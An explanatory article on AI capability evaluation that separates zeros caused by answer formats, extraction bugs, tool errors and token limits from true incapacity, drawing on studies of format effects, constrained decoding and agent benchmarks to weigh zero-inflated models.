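# Telling format-induced zeros from true incapacity in AI capability evaluations with zero-inflated models

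## What a zero can mean in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solve a maths problem, repair software or answer questions about chemistry. Developers, governments and outside testers run these evaluations to compare systems and to judge whether a system could be dangerous. In many of them, a program gives the system a task, collects the answer and records a 1 for success or a 0 for anything else.

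An AI system may score zero on a test because it lacks the ability, because it made a mistake on that occasion, or because something in the test ruled out success, such as a tool that crashed or an answer format that the scoring program could not parse. Statisticians handle other data with a surplus of zeros using zero-inflated models, in which some of the zeros have a separate cause. Whether these models can help with AI scores depends on where the zeros come from.

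### From task to score

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function that maps a list of tokens (numbered fragments of words) to a score for every token that could come next. This function does not take in or produce text, so the model needs added machinery to answer a question. A template wraps the question in instructions, and a tokenizer cuts the result into tokens. The model computes its scores, a sampling procedure picks one token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

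If the task involves tools, software looks for tool calls in the reply, runs them and feeds the results back until the model gives an answer or runs out of tokens or time. An extraction step then searches the output for the answer, for instance the number after "Final answer". A grader compares the answer with a stored solution or runs tests on it, then scores the attempt 0 or 1.

The *harness* is the software that delivers tasks, runs tool calls, extracts answers and records scores. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness from an agent harness, but here the word covers both. The *delivery format* is how a task reaches the model and how its answer must come back: the prompt, the answer schema, the tools, and the limits on tokens and time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists these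 items under several headings, with the form of the response under "task mode" and the tools and token limits under "operational context". An *attempt* is one run of one model on one task in one delivery format, scored 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

### One multiplication, three zeros

In a hypothetical task, a model must multiply 4,817 by 3,926 without a calculator, and the grader accepts only the exact string 18911542.

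One model has no working method for multiplying numbers of this size. On every run, it produces a plausible but wrong eight-digit number. This is *true incapacity*: a success probability at or near zero, even when nothing blocks the attempt. The definition includes probabilities near zero because a system without the capability can still succeed by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has a minute chance of printing 18911542, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the same idea in its definitions, setting a tiny threshold below which success on a task counts as statistically impossible and a higher one above which the model counts as able to solve the task reliably.

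A second model usually gets this product right, but on this run it drops a carry. The result is a *sampling zero*, a zero from an attempt that could have succeeded.

A third model replies 18,911,542, which is correct, but the harness records a 0 because the grader compares strings and the commas do not match. This is a *blocked attempt*, meaning one that could not succeed whatever the model's ability, because of the format, a tool, a limit or a refusal. If the prompt had asked for digits only, one could fairly blame the model for the commas, and the evaluator would have to decide whether following instructions is part of the ability under test. Anthropic's engineers describe a real grader that made a similar error, rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

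All three models have the same 0 in the score file. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

### The blocking rate and the unblocked success probability

Two probabilities describe the situation. The *blocking rate*, π, is the probability that an attempt, or a whole task, is blocked. The *unblocked success probability*, p, is the probability of success when nothing blocks the attempt. To score a 1, an attempt has to escape the block and then succeed, so if blocking and success are independent,

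expected score = (1 − π) × p.

Suppose π is 0.4 and p is 0.75, so the expected score is 0.45. A model with no blocking and a p of 0.45 has the same expected score, and so does a model with a π of 0.5 and a p of 0.9. Running more attempts estimates the 0.45 more precisely but doesn't help distinguish the three cases. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. π and p are not identified from an average score alone. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, raise a broader version of the problem for public leaderboards, where one total can combine capability and evaluation artifacts "in unknown proportions".

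A zero-inflated model tries to separate the factors of the product. It labels some zeros as *structural zeros*, which it attributes to a separate process that permits no success. That process is meant to represent blocking. But the label comes from the model's equations, and a p of exactly zero also permits no success. The model can therefore label a zero as structural when the task is simply beyond the AI system, which is the mistake an evaluator most wants to avoid.

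An evaluator can report a score in two simple ways when some attempts were blocked. *Zero-filled accuracy* counts blocked attempts as failures and divides the successes by all attempts, which estimates (1 − π)p. *Valid-only accuracy* divides the successes by the unblocked attempts. It estimates p if the evaluator knows which attempts were blocked and independence holds.

Independence can easily fail. For example, a test might have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with p = 0.9 and π = 0.1 on the easy ones and p = 0.3 and π = 0.5 on the hard ones. The average ability, the mean of p, is 0.6. Valid-only accuracy is about 0.69, because the easy tasks supply most of the valid attempts. Zero-filled accuracy is 0.48, and the product of the averages of 1 − π and p, 0.7 × 0.6, is 0.42, so none of these three correctly calculated figures equals the average ability.

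### Performance as delivered, or ability with nothing in the way

The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One possible question is how well the system performs as delivered. A company choosing an AI agent for customer service will buy the model together with its tools and limits, and if a tool crashes while processing a refund, the customer doesn't get the refund. Zero-filled accuracy, which counts blocked attempts as failures, is therefore the right measure for that company, as long as the test's format resembles the one in use.

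The other question is what the system could do if nothing blocked it, which makes p the quantity to estimate. A zero caused by the test's parser should not reassure someone assessing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because an attacker will not use that parser.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. It says a protocol should reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical. It also says that some evaluations aim to measure a model's best performance, and that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Finding a better prompt is called capability elicitation. The guidance warns that evaluators may underestimate a model without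 elicitation, but that elicitation can also overfit to the test.

Harding and Sharadin separate the two questions with an example. Suppose a content filter catches every harmful output of a certain kind before a user sees it. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such output, but the model alone keeps a general ability to do so, which the filter "masks".

### Competence and performance

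Cognitive scientists have drawn a form of this distinction since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, separating *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A student can pass without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) redefines both terms without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

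Their complaint is that researchers apply the distinction to AI in one direction only. Everyone has learned to ask whether a good score came from memorised answers. Far fewer ask whether a bad score came from something other than inability, and Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of not asking "auxiliary oversight". They list three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide a competence:

- demands of the task that have nothing to do with the ability under test
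- limits on how much computation the model may do before it answers
- interference inside the model, where one learned mechanism disrupts another

Only the first two can come from the delivery format. Interference inside the model belongs to p because it would occur in any format.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how the demands of a test can hide a model's abilities. In one comparison, they asked models to answer "1" or "2" to show which of two sentences was more grammatical. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. The direct method generally gave better results. Across 13 open models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the gap between demanding and undemanding methods tended to shrink as models grew, and this effect was statistically significant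 for three of the four abilities tested. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had no fine-tuning, so we can't use these results to estimate the size of the gap in current systems. But the concern is still relevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a base model that could not respond in the form a test required, yet may have shown the relevant competence in the probabilities it gave to different completions.

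Hu and Frank also separate task demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the task more difficult. Turning the sum into a word problem changes the task demands, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Most auxiliary demands make success less likely but still possible. If the word-problem version halves a model's success rate, it produces many extra zeros, all from attempts that could have succeeded. The format lowers p and leaves π unchanged. A zero-inflated model is designed for formats that either block success entirely or don't affect it, so it will not neatly fit a format that only makes the task harder.

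Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They give "trying" a minimal, testable meaning. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the model was not adding.

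Their evaluation procedure discards outputs on which the model did not try and looks for reliable success among the rest. This is close to valid-only accuracy and shares a weakness they acknowledge, which is that discarding more outputs leaves less evidence to support a conclusion. The two approaches don't match exactly. A refusal is a non-attempt in their sense but still counts as an attempt in a score file. The model that wrote 18,911,542 made a successful attempt that the grader failed to credit.

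### Ability relative to a set of formats

One could object that p, "the probability of success when nothing blocks the attempt", is defined for a situation that cannot occur. No one has observed a language model answer a question without some format. Without the template, the sampling procedure and the grader, the model is only a function that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers.

A format-free ability is ill-defined, as the objection says, but an evaluator can instead define ability relative to a named set of formats. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) does this for wording. It defines a model's true accuracy on a question as its expected accuracy over all natural rephrasings of that question, and treats the effect of any one phrasing as a deviation that averages out to zero. The evaluator has to vary the phrasing deliberately, because the true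 accuracy is not identified if a benchmark's phrasings are not independent draws from those rephrasings. One could then add any constant to the true accuracy, subtract the same constant from the effect of the phrasing, and predict the same data.

After naming the set of formats, an evaluator still has to choose how to combine the results. Jo and Wilson average the results. Harding and Sharadin require only that the model reliably succeed when it tries under *some* set of conditions, which amounts to taking the best result. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time in plain text and 10% of the time in a strict schema (invented figures), the average is 50% and the best is 90%. The best is the natural choice for someone worried about misuse, because a determined user will look for the format that works. Under either rule, the set also determines what counts as a block. If every format in the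 set demands the strict schema, failure to produce it counts as a lack of ability relative to that set, not as a block.

### Questions to ask about a source of zeros

A *persistent block*, such as one caused by a missing file, affects every attempt at a task in a given format. A *per-attempt block* occurs independently on each attempt, so a retry may avoid it. If each attempt has a 0.4 chance of being blocked, the chance that ten attempts are all blocked is about one in ten thousand. Some causes fall in between. For example, Anthropic warns that runs that fail because of one shared limit, such as too little memory, are not independent.

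Repeating a test does not distinguish a persistent block from true incapacity, because both produce only zeros. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model. This is sensible for everyday tasks but much weaker for a test designed to be beyond current systems. A hundred failures also don't prove that p is zero, since a model with a p of 0.03 will fail 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time.

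Some causes of zeros depend on task difficulty. A server outage affects easy and hard tasks alike, but a token limit is more likely to cut off long solutions, which hard problems tend to need. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared two benchmarks under the same output cap. Three Qwen models gave an available answer in 398 of 450 outputs on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and in all 450 on ARC, a set of science questions. The comparison covers only those set-ups and does not isolate difficulty as the cause, but the pattern matters because it breaks the independence that the simple product needs. The comma example can have the same problem, because only numbers above 999 have commas, and larger numbers are harder to multiply.

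Some blocked attempts leave a trace in the log. A crashed tool usually leaves an error message, a reply that hit the token limit stops mid-sentence, and an answer marked wrong because of a comma still shows the correct number in the transcript. An evaluator can count these cases instead of inferring them. Cases that leave no trace are harder to identify. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in crisis, found that models often left out things a good reply should contain, and that "omission and inability yield identical output". Telling the two apart required further probes of 22 of the 25 models. Only 4.1% of the lost marks were due to a model's inability to distinguish a reply that met the criterion from one that did not.

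## Answer formats that lose correct answers or lower accuracy

An answer format can lower a score in two ways. The harness may fail to credit a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, as with the commas in 18,911,542, which blocks the attempt. Or the format may make the model reason worse and reach a wrong answer, which the harness reads correctly. This lowers p without blocking the attempt.

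### One set of outputs, three scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and scored the saved outputs with three answer-extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%. Accepting only a number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%. The third rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign at the end, often picked up a number from the middle of the working and gave 54.6%. All three rules scored the same outputs, so the 36-point spread comes from the extraction rules and not from the model's ability.

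Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. Accuracy was 77.2% when Verma let the model write a reply and read the letter from it. A second method compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply, where this model did not reliably put its answer. That method gave 21.1%, while random guessing would give about 25%. A scorer that reads the wrong position still sometimes picks the right letter, so a statistical model that treats every attempt blocked by the format as a certain zero is slightly wrong here.

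### Correct answers in the wrong place

In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the developer's scores for Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their scores were 20 to more than 40 points lower. They suspected the prompt, which came from a training dataset called DAPO and asked for a last line beginning "Answer:". Qwen3 models tend to put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around it, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

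To test this, they ran four sizes of Qwen3 on MATH-500 and on two 30-problem sets from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem. One prompt asked for a boxed answer and another for an "Answer:" line. They counted the outputs with a correct boxed answer that scored 0 because the extractor was looking for "Answer:". These made up 18.1% of all samples from the 4-billion-parameter model, and the share fell as model size increased.

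| Model | Score, boxed prompt | Score, "Answer:" prompt | Correct but missed | Gap still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7% | 35.6% | 18.1 points | 21.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 55.2% | 9.5 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 48.5% | 3.9 points | 24.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 48.4% | 2.7 points | 25.0 points |

The boxed column is an average of the published benchmark scores, weighted by number of problems. The same weighting reproduces the combined "Answer:" scores that Sang and colleagues report for the three benchmarks.

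These counts let an evaluator estimate π and p separately, which an average score alone does not allow. Qwen3-4B produced a correct answer in 53.7% of its attempts at the "Answer:" prompt, and the extractor missed about a third of those correct answers. If it missed wrong answers equally often, π was about 0.34 and p about 0.54, and (1 − π)p gives the recorded 35.6%. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives a π of 0.05.

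The last column is harder to interpret because the two conditions used different graders. The boxed grader accepted mathematically equivalent answers, while the "Answer:" grader required an exact string match, so a correct answer on the right line could still fail if the model wrote it differently. The unexplained gap may therefore reflect real damage to the model's reasoning, more lost answers, or both. Since the prompt did ask for an "Answer:" line, an evaluator who counts following instructions as part of the ability would treat the lost answers as real failures.

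### When the extractor favours one model

Several teams have found harnesses that lose a larger share of some models' answers than of others', which can change the ranking. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompt asked for a line reading "The answer is" followed by a letter, but the scorer took the last option mentioned in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded an option from the explanation instead. On one test this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, because the bug penalised only the wordier models.

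In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a trained model's score seemed to collapse to 6.9%. The researchers read about 340 outputs by hand and found that a parser bug caused the entire drop. Training had changed how the model phrased its final answer, so the extraction patterns no longer matched it.

Other losses are tiny. The checker used in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) failed to strip a degree sign, so it rejected 62° when the stored answer was 62. Fixing this changed 237 of 57,600 verdicts, all from wrong to right. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the researchers used a model to sort wrong MATH-500 answers into format errors and reasoning errors, checked the format errors by hand, and found them rare for every model. The rate of lost answers evidently depends on the combination of model and harness, so an evaluator has to measure it for each one.

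### Understated baselines in reinforcement learning

Correct answers lost to formatting can also make a training method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the untrained model loses points to the format, training can raise its score just by teaching it the format.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, some using random rewards or no external rewards. They compared each paper's score for the original model, before reinforcement learning, with the developer's published score or a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had reported too low a score for the original model, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the original model's properly measured score.

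The best-known of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported MATH-500 gains of 28.8 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with a reward for format alone. Graphcore's summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the paper's baseline was 49.4%, while others measured 64.3%. Subtracting the 14.9-point difference leaves gains of 13.9, 6.5 and 1.5 points, so the format reward has almost no effect, but the correct rewards still have a sizeable one.

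This subtraction assumes that a better harness would have helped only the untrained model. If the trained model was losing answers too, its real gain was larger. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers, which can't settle this, and they ask future papers to release model weights and individual outputs so that others can run both models on one harness. Extraction also doesn't account for all 14.9 points. They list sampling temperature, token limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt as other likely causes.

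Another of the seven papers shows how easy it is to misread a format effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%. When they rewarded the model for any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong, the score still rose to 65.0%. This gain looks like it came from recovering answers the model had been producing all along.

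Wang and colleagues asked a second model to judge whether the untrained model's responses contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. The judge put accuracy at 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% from rule-based scoring, so the rules had missed hardly any correct answers. Only about 60% of the untrained model's responses contained a box, and about 40% ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching an answer. Format training got the model to finish problems it had been leaving unfinished. A zero that disappears after a little format training can therefore come from a response that never contained the correct answer.

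### The Format Tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate over whether formats damage reasoning itself. It reported that models were less accurate when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, a common notation for passing data between programs. A later causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026).

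*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of answer formats. It compares answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX with free-form answers to the same questions, using six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models. The reasoning tasks were MATH-500, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic.

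To avoid counting lost answers as bad reasoning, the evaluation harness first tried to parse the required format and, if that failed, searched the text for the answer. This worked for the multiple-choice tests but not for MATH-500, where the scoring program kept rejecting correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup. The program rejected an answer that a language model used as a judge accepted in 10.5% of all Markdown responses, compared with 3.3% of all free-form responses. Switching to the judge cut the average measured loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from lost answers.

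The remaining loss in accuracy was real. When the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, every open-weight model lost accuracy on average, by between 0.9 and 6.6 points. Across all combinations of model, task and format, with and without enforcement, 76 of 144 comparisons were statistically significant, and 72 of those were losses. Accuracy fell most consistently on mathematics. On GPQA, only 7 of 48 comparisons were significant, though a loss of a few points is hard to detect with 198 questions.

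### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Besides asking for a format, a harness can enforce it through *constrained decoding*. At each step, software checks which tokens the format's grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. The output then parses unless generation stops early. But the check covers only the next token, so it can lead the model to write a sentence it would not otherwise have written. Many researchers had blamed this for the loss of accuracy.

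Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding by running the same prompts with and without the constraint. Across the open-weight models, the constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 57.3% without the constraint and 55.7% with it, both below the 61.5% for free-form answers. On one set of matched prompts, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the constraint lowered it by another 1.6.

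These accuracy figures count correct answers even when the surrounding format is broken. On the same outputs, a strict harness would have blocked 44.3% of the unconstrained attempts for invalid formatting. Assuming for illustration that valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be correct, the score would have been about 32% without the constraint, compared with about 51% with it. Constrained decoding would seem to have greatly improved the model's ability, when it had only prevented answers from being blocked for their format.

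Verma reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss comes from. On 200 GSM8K problems with three open models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B is the only model in both studies. Asking it for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on GSM8K, whereas Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 9.1 on MATH-500. The gap may be due to MATH-500's harder problems or to differences in prompts and scoring. Across the two studies, the loss from enforcement varies a lot between models, so an average over six models may not predict the loss for a seventh.

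Enforcing a format does help when formatting errors cause correct answers to be lost. In Verma's test of function calling, where a model must name a function and its arguments in a prescribed notation, constrained decoding raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and its share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. The additional correct calls probably had the right content before but were malformed. Constrained decoding did not improve the results of two other models, which already produced valid calls every time.

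Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat its answer. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. The models evidently had the ability, but the format made them less likely to show it. One possible reason is that the format changed the length of responses. Formatted answers were shorter by a median of 162 tokens, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where length had changed the most.

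Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. However, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points under constrained decoding in XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. This is the closest the study comes to a format that stops a model from answering correctly at all, but the model still scored 29.5% on one such prompt.

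### Capacity, Not Format

Fan argues that the loss of accuracy depends on how much spare capacity a model has. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and a JSON template with many required fields, including a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, a check on every step and an alternative method. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.5% in JSON, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 89.3% to 88.7%. On the much easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

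A longer prompt could have caused the drop in accuracy, so Fan also asked for the same information in plain prose. Haiku scored 80.7% in prose, so the JSON format accounts for the remaining 28 points of the drop.

The harness had no parse failures even though the token limit cut off many responses, because when it couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the response. Haiku hit the limit of 2,048 tokens on 49% of its JSON responses, and 45 of those 49 were wrong. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its ordinary score. Most of Haiku's extra zeros were therefore blocked attempts, in which the JSON format made the response too long to fit within the limit.

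GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never hit the limit, and raising the limit increased its score only from 34% to 36%. Its zeros came from complete answers that the harness had read but that were wrong. When Fan let it reason first and write the JSON afterwards, it recovered 87% of the lost points. Both models dropped around 30 points in the same format on the same problems, and a score file doesn't show that the causes differ.

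The size of the loss also depended on the format. With a short template that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, about the same as without JSON. It scored 47.1% with a template that had structured steps and 36.3% with the full template. Accuracy was lowest with forced function calling, where the model had to submit its answer as the arguments of a function. In practice it wrote no reasoning beforehand, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the function was optional, GPT-4o-mini did not call it on 92 of 100 problems and scored 57%.

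### The disagreement over frontier models

Lee and colleagues conclude that recent closed models lose little or no accuracy when they must answer in a set format. Fan replies that these models only seem unaffected because the tests were too easy for them. When Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than any Lee and colleagues tested, had to answer in JSON, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems and by 4.0 points on GPQA Diamond.

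The evidence for this is thin. On AIME, 10 problems went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The GPQA result was no clearer. Pooling the two gives a significant result, but Fan labels this analysis exploratory, and adding a third test of 500 very hard problems removes the significance. On that third test, Opus scored 28.8% and lost 0.2 points in JSON. Fan calls this a floor effect, but accuracy could have dropped much further from 28.8%.

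Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's study but gained slightly in the study by Lee and colleagues. Differences in set-up explain most of this discrepancy. Lee and colleagues used a simple template and allowed 8,192 tokens. With a similarly simple template, Fan also found no loss for Haiku, which scored 90.3% with JSON and 86.0% without it.

Sonnet's apparent immunity is less certain than the main results suggest. It first scored 93% with the full JSON template, but scored 60% and 63% in a later rerun. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service. That may be right, but Sonnet's other conditions stayed stable, so the changes would have to have affected only the longest template. The question remains open because each test used only 100 problems and outsiders can't inspect the models.

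### Why two states are too few

A statistical model in which every attempt is either blocked or unaffected predicts that a format with a fixed blocking rate will remove the same fraction of the score on every test. Fan's single-run results for GPT-4o-mini can be used to check this. The last column gives the inferred blocking rate, assuming that blocking caused the whole drop in score.

| Test | Free-form | JSON | Implied π |
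|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.0% | 91.0% | 0.04 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.0% | 66.0% | 0.27 |
| Logical deduction | 79.0% | 71.0% | 0.10 |
| MATH, hardest level | 60% | 34% | 0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro (law, physics, philosophy) | 51.3% | 32.0% | 0.38 |

The implied rate varies tenfold and is highest on the two tests that are hardest for the model. A statistical analysis of all four models also found that losses tended to be larger where a model had a smaller margin of ability. The object-tracking result is an exception to this tendency.

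A graded penalty fits this better. Suppose a format lowers the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1 on every task (an invented figure). A task with p = 0.95 drops to about 0.87, one with p = 0.60 drops to 0.36, and one with p = 0.05 drops to 0.02. In percentage points, the loss is large for tasks of middling difficulty and small for tasks the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The format produces many new zeros without blocking any attempt.

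An evaluator who fitted a two-state model to the hard mathematics results could attribute 43% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts to blocking. The logs show no truncated responses or extraction failures, so the evaluator would be searching for a nonexistent bug.

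## Tool errors, broken tasks and token limits

An AI agent uses tools, such as a browser, a calendar or a robot arm, and may need to call them dozens of times to finish one task. The harness has to parse a reply on every turn, not just once as in a test with a single written answer. Tools can also break, and limits can end the run early.

### Where an agent run can stop

At the start of each turn, the harness sends the model the task, the history so far and a description of every tool. The model should reply with a call in the prescribed notation. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a robot arm and counted three kinds of format error: replies with no call, calls that the parser cannot read, and calls that parse but break the rules for tool names and arguments.

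A valid call can still fail when the harness runs it. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) lists six runtime errors: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused authorization, a server error, a malformed response, and a change in the parameters the tool accepts. Some faults freeze the whole run. For example, the paper notes that LangChain, a widely used agent framework, sets no time limit on requests by default, so a slow tool can leave an agent waiting forever.

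After an error, the harness either ends the run or shows the model the error message. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built their harness on OpenAI's Agents SDK, which by default ended the run, and changed it so that the agent could read the message and continue. With this change, a mistyped tool name would use up one turn instead of ending the whole attempt.

Otherwise the run ends when the model declares the task done or reaches a limit on turns, time or tokens. A checker then inspects the result, for example by looking for the right entry in a calendar. If the task has no solution, or the checker is faulty, every model gets a 0 at this step.

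### How often tool errors decide the outcome

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks involving real calendars, email, notes and reminders, and reported a tool failure in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass. This category covers missing, incomplete or misdirected entries in those applications, and the benchmark scores agents on the entries they leave behind. An agent that forgets to add a meeting therefore has a tool failure, even if every tool worked. Reading 95.4% as the share of failed runs blocked by broken tools would excuse almost every failure, including those that were the agent's own.

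Li and colleagues compared runs with and without tool errors on 108 tasks across 32 applications. For most models, the runs with errors succeeded less often, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. This may be because long, difficult tasks need more calls, which give more chances for an error, and are also harder to finish. Across models, there was no significant correlation between tool error rate and success rate. They suggest that error messages can even help an agent learn how a tool works. Calls to tools that do not exist seem more harmful, and the leading models made few of them.

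Wang and colleagues tracked what happened after each format error. In each of 1,503 episodes, every model had to sort objects into containers by calling "pick" and "place".

| Model | Episodes with a format error | Later made a valid call | Later changed the scene | Success rate, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 499 | 489 | 477 | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0 | – | – | 18.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1,304 | 1,244 | 1,127 | 9.5% |
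| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1,351 | 1,351 | 404 | 8.1% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 368 | 309 | 21 | 7.8% |

Qwen3-VL-2B made format errors in 1,351 episodes, mostly by leaving out the call, but it later produced a valid call in all of them. A format error is therefore not a structural zero by itself. No model had more than 60 episodes (4.0%) in which it made an error and every remaining turn was malformed. Qwen3.8-Max made format errors in a third of its episodes and still had the highest success rate, while Qwen3.7-Plus made none and completed only 18% of the tasks.

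Wang and colleagues conclude that call-format errors do little to distort their comparison, but the 4% figure may understate their effect. The harness allows 2*N* + 4 turns for a task with *N* target objects. From the initial state, a perfect run takes 2*N* + 1 turns (a pick and a place for each object, then a call to finish), which leaves three to spare. In the episodes with errors, Qwen3-VL-2B lost about three turns on average. If malformed turns count toward the limit, an agent can return to the right format and still run out of turns. Qwen3-VL-2B changed the scene after an error in only 404 of the 1,351 episodes. It is unclear from the counts whether, in the rest, it ran out of turns, stopped too early or pointed at the wrong objects.

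An evaluator can test whether an error causes failure by injecting one. Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks with a known correct tool call, intercepted the model's first call and returned one of the six runtime errors. The model earned full credit if it then made the correct call again. Across 21 models, accuracy averaged nearly 30 points lower than on the same tasks without errors. Every attempt could still succeed, so the error lowered p without blocking the attempt.

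They also classified 808 failures by a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use tools through reinforcement learning. In 53.0% of them, the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In the other 47.0%, it made no call and often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and to try again later. They then trained the same base model on deliberately messy tasks, with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions but no runtime errors. This version failed 702 times and gave up less often. The harness was the same, so the improvement came from the model, which supports counting these zeros as part of p. But the scoring rule is debatable for some errors. A model that reports a refused authorization instead of retrying gets a 0, although that might be the right response in a real office.

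### When tool use is part of the ability

Whether a failed tool call counts as a block depends on the purpose of the test. In a chemistry test that supplies a calculator as an aid, a malformed call is a block because it hides the model's ability in chemistry. In a test of tool use, the same call is a genuine failure because writing a valid call is part of the task.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and loses another 20 to malformed calls that end the run. An evaluator of tool use should report the zero-filled accuracy, 40%. An evaluator of chemistry could report the valid-only accuracy, 50%, as long as malformed calls were no more common on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

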